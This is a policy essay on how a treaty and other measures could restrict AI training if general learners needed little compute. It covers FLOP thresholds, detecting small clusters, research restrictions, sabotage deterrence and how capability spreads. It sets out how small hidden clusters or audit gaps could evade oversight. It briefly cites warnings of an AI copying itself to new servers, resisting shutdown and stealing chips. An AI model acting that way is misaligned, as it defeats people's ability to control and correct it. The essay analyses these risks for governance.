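Export controls limit what particular countries can buy. An international agreement could limit what anyone may train, including companies in the United States and China. Most proposals would regulate any AI trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). One draft agreement sets its limits low enough to cover a general learner trained with 10^24 FLOP, or even 10^23. Enforcing those limits would be much harder, because a project that small leaves few traces.

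### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto decisions by its technical body. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

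| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

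The ban starts at the central brain-based estimate of the compute a general learner would need, far below the European and Californian thresholds. A learner that needed only 10^23 FLOP would fall below the ban but still require approval. Inspectors could approve only techniques on an official whitelist, which would not include a completely new method. On paper, the agreement would deal with the small-compute scenario much better than any existing law.

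Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they think models trained with less are safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters through learning, so a continual learner would be in a training run whenever it was switched on. At 10^15 FLOP per second, one copy would reach 10^22 FLOP in 116 days. Even if the count restarted for each customer, anyone who bought a copy would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors within four months.

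Monitors would also have to tell training apart from inference, since the coalition would let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. But running a continual learner also trains it, and a copy that fits on three chips might not need fast connections between machines.

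### Sixteen chips outside monitoring

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every country would have to move its larger clusters into declared facilities or put the existing sites under monitoring. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. An RTX 4090 gaming card counts as about a third of an H100 by processing performance, so the limit would not affect ordinary owners. The coalition would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards.

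Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The amount of training they could do unnoticed depends on how efficiently they run. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and reach half their peak speed.

| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at 40 percent of 16-bit peak | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
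| 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues assume | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 8 H100s at 40 percent of 16-bit peak | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |

Scher and colleagues call it "somewhat impractical" to reach the banned level this way. That is reasonable if a team needs 10^24 FLOP, since few start-ups would wait five years for a single result. If a learner needs only 10^23 FLOP, a team could train one illegally in six months without owning a cluster it had to declare. The protection therefore depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and the brain estimates are far too uncertain to settle that. Lowering the limit to eight H100s, which they say may become necessary, would only double the time.

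Teams might also combine several permitted clusters. The draft would limit a cluster's memory and connections partly to prevent this, and it would also restrict research on training across scattered sites.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The 80 H100s that could train the 10^24 FLOP learner in a year would be illegal outside a monitored facility, but inspectors might well miss them.

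Better algorithms would make the limit obsolete even without a new kind of learner. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the permitted cluster must shrink at the same rate to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

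Future chips might have meters that count their operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Chips already sold would not have them. A meter could show that a small cluster had done 10^23 FLOP, but not whether the cluster had trained a general learner or run a company's chatbot.

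A small project could also go unnoticed inside a large company. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and have independent auditors check how much goes to making AI more capable. This would help slow a race that depends on enormous experiments. But if a company had a million H100s and its auditors could account for 99.9 percent of the computing done on them in a year, the remaining 0.1 percent would be 1,000 H100-years, enough to train the 10^24 FLOP learner 12 times.

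### *The Closing Window*

A new learning method would be especially hard for governments to contain because they could not undo its discovery. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, rates four of them as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of those five are continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive without human help.

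The spread of chips is difficult to reverse but not impossible, since police could find and seize a hidden cluster, and most chips wear out or become obsolete. The spread of a training method could not be reversed once thousands of people had read about it.

Barnett argues that a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Neither condition would hold if general AI could be learned on little compute. Lowering the limit helps only while training still requires clusters large enough to detect. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, because the necessary hardware would be in ordinary homes.

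Training on a single card is an extreme version of the small-compute scenario. It would be feasible only if engineers improved greatly on the brain, as Steven Byrnes expects, or were willing to wait decades. But compute governance would be in serious trouble well before training needed so little hardware, since even eight H100s in an office are hard to detect.

Deleting a dangerous model may not reassure anyone, since copies could remain. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. Training normally leaves copies on many chips, and the best downloadable models take up around a terabyte. Deletion would be even harder to verify for a compact learner. If Byrnes is right that an adult's knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, a copy could fit on a memory stick, and 16 H100s could run six learners at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

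Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Most of the specific proposals concern hardware, such as tracking existing chips and keeping chip manufacturing in a few places. One proposal, that governments discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage renting instead, would help somewhat with monitoring small projects. A team that wanted eight H100s would then appear in a cloud provider's records, although a team using gaming cards would not.

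In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest that experts lower it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This could keep up with steady progress, but if a new method cut the compute needed a thousandfold in one step, the experts would learn that the threshold was too high only after somebody had used the method successfully.

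### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues propose to address this problem by stopping people from discovering the method. Their agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or dramatically reduces the compute it needs, along with work on better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing the banned research.

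These restrictions could extend beyond deep learning. Under the proposal, the coalition might add brain-inspired AI, for example, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Richard Sutton's Oak Lab would be an obvious candidate for restriction. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were limited. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Barnett's earlier count of innovations also supports their argument, since about half of those innovations would have been possible under very tight compute caps.

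Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

Neither precedent is very close. Someone who learns how to build an atomic bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be found by inspectors. In the small-compute scenario, someone who learned the method would need only a few chips. The biologists at Asilomar could describe the experiments they wanted to avoid, whereas nobody knows which line of research leads to a general learner. Officials would have to restrict a broad area of research, and a detailed list of forbidden ideas would show determined researchers where to look.

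The restrictions would do harm even if no such method exists. AI that learned from less data and with less computation would help hospitals with few patient records and reduce AI's demand for electricity. A ban on improving general methods could block much of that work, although the draft allows exceptions for specific uses.

The paper acknowledges that authoritarian governments could misuse the agreement, but argues that unrestricted development is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is weaker if thousands of groups could build powerful AI, because control would be less concentrated and governments would have to watch individual researchers as well as data centres to enforce the ban. The danger of people misusing AI or losing control of it would remain, and might be greater with so many groups involved.

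### What governments could watch instead of chips

If a project uses too few chips to attract attention, governments could look for its people, its money or the results of its work. How useful these signs are depends on whether governments are looking for the team that discovers the method or for somebody copying it later. The table gives rough judgements, assuming that a small company discovers the method.

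| What governments watch | Would it reveal the discoverers? | Would it reveal a copier? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Possibly, if they are already known in the field | Unlikely | Supervision of people because of what they know |
| Publications | If they publish early results | No | Loss of freedom to publish, if officials review papers first |
| Cloud customers | As one AI customer among thousands | As one AI customer among thousands | Less private use of computers |
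| Funding | Probably, if they raise millions | No | Financial surveillance, less money for unusual ideas |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Rarely | Some false accusations |
| Effects after release | Yes, if many people use the learner | Only if the effects are conspicuous | Less anonymity online |

An agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas of research. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might reveal, for example, that several experts had left their jobs for an unnamed company.

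Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. If each interviewer did four interviews a day for 220 days a year, interviewing the technical staff twice a year would take about 11 interviewers, and interviewing the conference attendees as often would take 160. But a discoverer could come from outside both groups. John Carmack came from video games, and many ARC competitors work independently. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and interviewing all of them twice a year would take 18,000 interviewers.

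Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that interviews would matter much less if AI systems did the research. Even if the system worked, thousands of people who had done nothing wrong would have to explain their work to foreign officials for as long as the agreement lasted. Some of them, including people who work on safety, would probably leave the field.

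Officials could read new papers and published code for signs of unusually efficient learning. They might notice a series of partial results before anyone combined them into a general learner. But they would miss teams that published nothing, and by the time they recognised a complete method, other readers would have it too.

Reviewing papers before publication would solve the second problem, but it would severely restrict science and prevent other scientists from checking mistaken claims. It is also unsettled whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech in the US. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

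**Cloud customers.** Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy using such records and measurements of the machines. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies could also check who owns a business that rents chips and ask what it wants them for.

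Such monitoring would be good at finding large projects. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A team renting eight H100s would look like thousands of other start-ups, even if the software correctly identified its work as AI training. The team might also divide its work among several providers or buy its own machines. To learn more, officials would have to inspect customers' code and data, which could include medical records and trade secrets.

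**Funding.** Investors and grant-makers usually want to know what a team is trying to build, so an agency could ask them about proposals for general learners. Keen Technologies' $20 million in funding and Ineffable Intelligence's $1 billion were both public knowledge. Searching for a method may well require funding on that scale, because it could involve many failed runs.

If the method took 10^23 FLOP, copying it would cost about $140,000 in computing, which some people could pay from their savings. Governments could find such projects only by examining fairly small payments, most of which would have nothing to do with AI. Investors might avoid unusual research that could attract an investigation, which would favour the methods that large companies already use.

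**Whistleblowers.** A team member could reveal what the team was doing even if it used ordinary computers and published nothing. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality contract that silenced them, and offer them asylum abroad.

If each member of a project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, someone would almost certainly report a 1,000-person project that year. For a team of ten, the chance would be about 10 percent. The real figure for a small team is probably lower, because its founders can choose people who agree with them. A person working alone has no colleagues who could report the project.

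Protecting whistleblowers would restrict science much less than the other methods, because it doesn't require monitoring people who are not under suspicion. An agency would need to check accusations carefully, since a competitor or an unhappy former employee could invent one. The draft allows at most 20 international challenge inspections a year in each country, and the United States and China must both agree to each one. Twenty inspections might be enough for suspicious data centres, but not for thousands of offices.

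A general learner would be hard to hide once many people used it. For example, a tiny company might suddenly offer software, legal advice and engineering work at very low prices, or investigators might trace a series of cyberattacks to the same unfamiliar system. Governments could look for such signs without restricting research, and the signs would also reveal learners that nobody had noticed during training.

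Looking for automated activity would miss an owner who used the learner quietly, for example to trade shares or design a weapon. It would also detect a learner only after it was already running. Barnett warns that removing the learner might then be extraordinarily difficult if it could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. He cites a study of possible responses, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but even those might fail. Looking for automated activity everywhere would also mean monitoring ordinary people's communications, and might make it impossible to use many online services anonymously.

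Whistleblower protection and identity checks for large rentals seem worth having even if the small-compute scenario is unlikely, because they impose little burden and help with large projects too. Tracking thousands of researchers is much harder to justify. It would be most useful before anyone discovered the method, when governments would also have the least evidence that it existed. After publication, governments could not interview everyone able to copy the method, so they would have to rely more on limiting the damage.

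### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that countries might restrain one another without a treaty, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the reasoning. A superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so it would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to achieve this.

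Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or tampering with a model and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police their own developers and avoid provocative projects. Scher and colleagues include a similar threat in their draft, with military action as a last resort and a public statement of what would make the attacks stop.

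Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so each side needs to know how close the other is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is much harder to judge than the proposal assumes. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress, which also depends on new algorithms that are hard to see. Its example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country could miss a breakthrough and lose its chance to respond, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat and start a war. Closer spying might reduce these mistakes, but it could also help each side steal the other's methods and would add to the tension.

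Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that if AI development became less centralised or needed less compute, AI-assisted verification could help "in the far future". The AI Frontiers article objects that these tools do not exist and might arrive too late. That objection is especially serious if general AI can be learned on little compute, because such a learner could appear before anyone had built a tool to detect it.

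*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more optimistic about detection. It predicts that AI-driven research would speed up over months or years, leaving China time to notice American progress and respond. The exception is a sudden jump from a large algorithmic breakthrough, which it says would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. Steady progress may be a good reason to think the small-compute scenario unlikely, but deterrence would be least reliable if it happened.

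Even a rival that found the project might not be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a determined country's progress. Destroying a data centre worth billions of dollars could delay a project for years. But eighty H100s cost about $2.5 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and a government could replace them quickly. If the team kept copies of its code and partly trained learner elsewhere, it would lose very little work.

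False alarms would also become more common. Suppose an intelligence agency wrongly identifies a harmless site as dangerous 1 percent of the time. Checking 20 giant data centres would produce about one false alarm every five rounds, while checking 10,000 small clusters would produce about 100 every round. The original proposal recommends building data centres in remote places so that attacks on them would spare civilians, but a small cluster might be in an office building in the middle of a city.

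A coalition could instead threaten governments, holding each one responsible for projects on its territory. MIRI argues that an agreement could work even if some countries refused to join, because its members could control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. That control would matter much less if an outsider needed only 80 chips, so the coalition would depend more on sanctions and military threats. These might persuade a government to close a company that openly advertised a general learner. They would be less useful against a hidden team, because a government that searched honestly and found nothing could not prove that no such team existed.

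## How far and how fast the capability would spread

If one team built a general learner on little compute, the effect on everyone else would depend on how quickly others could get one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how abilities spread as training gets cheaper. The model explains why the largest companies usually stay ahead and helps identify when they would not.

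### Access and performance

In the model, money buys computation, and computation produces performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

The function f_h gives the FLOP that a budget in dollars buys, which rises as hardware gets cheaper, and f_a gives the performance achieved with that FLOP, which rises as algorithms get better.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers, large and small, get better performance from a given budget.

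Suppose a small team uses 10^23 FLOP a year, about what eight H100s can do, and a laboratory uses 10,000 times as much, or 10^27 FLOP. The laboratory's compute would cost about $1.4 billion, less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing budget, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, and that computation per dollar doubles every two years. The cost of reaching a given capability then falls about fourfold every year, or tenfold every 20 months. The table converts each budget into the FLOP it would be worth with today's methods and prices.

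| Years from now | Small team | Laboratory | Can the team match an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^23 | 10^27 | No |
| 1.7 | 10^24 | 10^28 | No |
| 3.3 | 10^25 | 10^29 | No |
| 5.0 | 10^26 | 10^30 | Yes |
| 6.7 | 10^27 | 10^31 | Yes |

The team needs nearly seven years to reach the laboratory's present position, and by then the laboratory is still 10,000 times ahead. If the laboratory also doubles its spending every two years, the team falls another three months behind each year. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the team would need about two years.

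Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will probably encounter most of the dangerous abilities first. Governments that watch those developers would then have some time to prepare before the abilities spread.

### Where the large laboratory's advantage would shrink

In the small-compute scenario, a new method makes general AI possible at 10^23 FLOP, so the team gets it without waiting for years of gradual progress. The laboratory could use the same method with 10,000 times the compute, if it knew how. It could certainly run more copies. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the team's eight chips could run 32 copies and the laboratory's 80,000 chips could run 320,000.

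It's less clear that the laboratory could build a much better learner. Under the best-known scaling law for language models, 10,000 times the compute cuts the part of the loss that training can remove to about a quarter of its earlier size. That reduction can make a model much more capable. xAI's Grok 4 is far more capable than GPT-3 and took only about 1,600 times as much compute to train (perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI), although better methods explain part of its advantage. Nobody knows whether a new kind of learner would follow a similar curve.

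On some tasks, performance reaches a point where further improvement matters little. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would be little more useful. Small developers catch up on such tasks because the access effect continues after the performance effect has stopped. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a slight advantage can still be worth a lot in a direct contest, such as share trading or a lawsuit. Steven Byrnes also thinks there is plenty of room to improve beyond human ability, since a learner could have more neurons than a person, think faster and combine what its copies learn.

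Extra chips also help less when learning depends on events that nobody can speed up. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of experience to learn, and the learner spends 200 of them waiting for patients to recover or customers to reply. The team's eight chips could run one learner at 32 times human speed, so the other 800 hours would take 25, and learning the whole job would take 225. Even with unlimited computing speed, the laboratory would need 200 hours, only 11 percent less. Training thousands of learners at once would help only if they could pool what they learned.

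The model also assumes that everyone benefits from a new method. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption in favour of large companies, which employ more researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A small team could also keep its method secret, and would then have a general learner that the laboratory could not build with 10^27 FLOP. If the method leaked, the laboratory could quickly train its own and run 10,000 times as many copies as the team.

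### The idea, the code and the trained learner

A leak could involve the idea behind the method, the code that implements it, or a trained learner. These three would spread at very different speeds.

An idea can spread through a paper, a conversation or an employee who changes jobs. Whoever hears it still has to write a working program, which may take months. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-mini in September 2024 without publishing the training method. By January 2025, four months later, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, a version of R1 small enough to run on one gaming graphics card scored 62 percent on a hard science test, against 60 percent for o1-mini. But DeepSeek's researchers had a fair idea of which methods to try, and an entirely new learning method might be much harder to guess.

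Code can spread in seconds. John Carmack estimates that the code for general AI would be tens of thousands of lines long, which would fit in a few megabytes. The recipient would still have to train the learner, which would take five weeks on 80 H100s if training required 10^23 FLOP. They might also need the simulated worlds in which the original learner trained, and those could be harder to copy than the program.

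The US government's failure to contain encryption software is a precedent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that protesters even printed the RSA code on T-shirts.

A trained learner would spread fastest in practice, because the recipient could use it immediately. If it took up 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised limit for an adult's knowledge, it would download in a little over two hours on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. A terabyte, roughly the size of the best downloadable language models, would take 22 hours. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers.

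A continual learner would keep learning after it was stolen, so its developer could not make the stolen copy obsolete just by improving the original. A stolen language model, by contrast, goes out of date unless its new owner can afford to retrain it.

People who could only send questions to the learner might imitate it through distillation, which can take little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it imitated, using 3 percent of the training compute. But the imitation might copy only what the learner could do at the time, not its ability to learn.

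### How long language models stay exclusive

Language models offer the best current evidence on how long an ability stays with its first developer. Studies usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the two on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks.

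| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models on Epoch AI's general index, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open models on AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models on Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models on public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open models on private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
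| Models that fit on one gaming card, Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The longer estimates are probably more accurate. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark but not for one they have never seen, and Epoch AI warns that small models are especially likely to benefit from such tuning. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The comparisons also leave out laboratories' unreleased systems.

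Reproducing an ability also takes less compute than reaching it first. The open model Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to get a given benchmark result also falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

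These lags are much shorter than the nearly seven years in the numerical example because the small team in the example had to train its own model, whereas most users of open models never train one. A company such as Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, pays for the training and gives away the model. So language-model abilities spread quickly mainly because a few well-funded companies decide to release them, and a government could try to influence those companies. If general AI took only 10^23 FLOP to train, thousands of groups could train it themselves once they had the code, and the ability would spread even if every large company kept its models private.

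### One secret lead, a few large firms or thousands of builders

| Outcome | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One secret lead | The method is hard to guess, nobody leaks it, and the learner improves very quickly |
| A few large firms | Extra compute keeps producing better learners, copies can pool what they learn, or training needs data that only large companies have |
| Thousands of builders | Someone publishes the code or a trained learner, and extra compute adds little except more copies |

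Byrnes gives the fullest argument for a secret lead. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability in two years at most, and possibly within one training run. The developers would have little reason to release a product along the way, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips and their engineers could achieve more by improving the learner. Early success could also make further success easier, since an AI that had stolen some chips would be better able to steal more.

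How far and how fast the capability would spread depends heavily on how quickly the learner improves. If it took five years to go from useful to superhuman, the team that built it would probably hire people, look for investors and sell something, and each step would give others a chance to discover the method. A small team can keep a secret more easily than a large company, but it has fewer people to turn an early lead into a lasting one. Byrnes thinks a leading group could use its head start for careful testing, but he expects the resulting delay to be months, not years.

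A few large firms could dominate even after the method became public, because they could run far more copies of the AI and already have customers. Pilz and colleagues note that a company can keep its position after losing its technical lead by building AI into products that people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software. Large firms would do especially well if their copies could pool experience, because the firm with the most customers would then have the AI that improves fastest.

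Thousands of builders could exist alongside these firms. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Who has the most chips matters for which country has the strongest AI workforce, and a few firms might account for nearly all of that strength. But one adequate learner is enough to raise the concern that somebody could design a pathogen, even if Google's learner is much better.

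If general AI could be learned on little compute, I think the first developer would most likely hold a secret lead for months, after which a few firms would dominate alongside thousands of smaller builders. A secret lead lasting years seems least likely, unless the learner became powerful enough to stop anyone else from building one.

### Sutton's case for decentralisation

Richard Sutton would welcome a world with many builders of general AI. In *The future of AI*, he argues that the politics of AI, like the politics of people, should seek decentralised cooperation and avoid centralised control based on fear. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* reports that he counts calls for pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power as attempts at centralised control, and likens them to speech restrictions and tariffs. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI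 fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he considers decentralised cooperation more sustainable and robust than giving everyone a common purpose.

There is a good argument for having many independent builders of general AI. If one company or government controls it, everyone else depends on its judgement and honesty. With many builders, a mistake by one is less likely to affect everyone, and people threatened by one learner can use another to defend themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more.

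Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Cooperation also works best when people need one another and can exclude those who cheat. Someone who secretly trains a learner to attack a power grid doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Sutton admits there are "countervailing intuitions", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, but replies that centralised control would stifle cooperation in the long run.

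*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a different objection, that people who had ruled out restraint in advance would have no plan if it turned out to be necessary for human survival. It therefore makes sense to develop ways to restrain AI development before anyone knows whether they will be needed. If general AI takes little compute, however, they might not work on small teams.

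### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for strong prevention in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably have used one, and the police could not have stopped them all.

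Bostrom thinks that a civilisation in this position might survive only with strong global governance and extremely effective policing, which might involve surveillance of everyone at all times. He recognises how dangerous such powers would be, and does not claim that a black ball definitely exists.

The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on the number of builders. Suppose each builder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year, independently of the others. With ten builders, the risk is 0.01 percent a year. With 10,000, it is almost 10 percent a year, or 63 percent over a decade, so it would not be enough for nearly all the builders to be careful.

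This calculation assumes that nobody can stop an attack once it has begun, which may be true only in some fields. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploited them. In biology, though, even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

The main reply to Bostrom is that prevention would demand ever more control and still fail. Toner imagines nuclear technology improving until a bomb needs only a tiny amount of uranium. Soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land. She adds that export controls are useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement", which is almost exactly the hardware in the small-compute scenario.

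Kapoor and Narayanan object that preventing the spread of AI relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training could defeat the policy. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. In the small-compute scenario, that breakthrough has happened. Bostrom could answer that this is why the policing would have to be so extreme, but the breakthrough also makes the policing much less likely to succeed.

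### Using the delay to build defences

Toner's alternative starts from what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in models that anyone can get. Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help hospitals and power companies improve their security. She supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying open releases, but not attempts to prevent the spread forever.

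Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures by the stage at which they work. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company could keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train employees to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones (remedy).

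These measures are unusually well suited to a world with thousands of AI builders, because none of them requires knowing who built the AI or how much compute it took. They also don't restrict beneficial uses, whereas a ban on virology knowledge in AI would hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists.

The biggest problem is that the buffer may be too short. AISI's 4 to 7 months already gives a hospital little time to replace its computer systems. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some abilities will become increasingly necessary as AI improves.

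Toner's approach needs a buffer, in which the public learns about an ability well before most people can use it. A general AI that learns on little compute could remove that buffer. If its discoverers kept it secret, nobody else would know what to prepare for. If they published the method, thousands of people could begin training at once. Byrnes doubts that there would be a buffer. Toner accepts that very fast progress might overwhelm her strategy, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

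Still, many of these defences don't depend on a warning. DNA screening would make it harder to build a pathogen whether the design came from a language model, a small-compute learner or a human biologist, and masks would also work against a natural epidemic. Governments could start on both now, and the money would be well spent even if nobody ever discovers the method.
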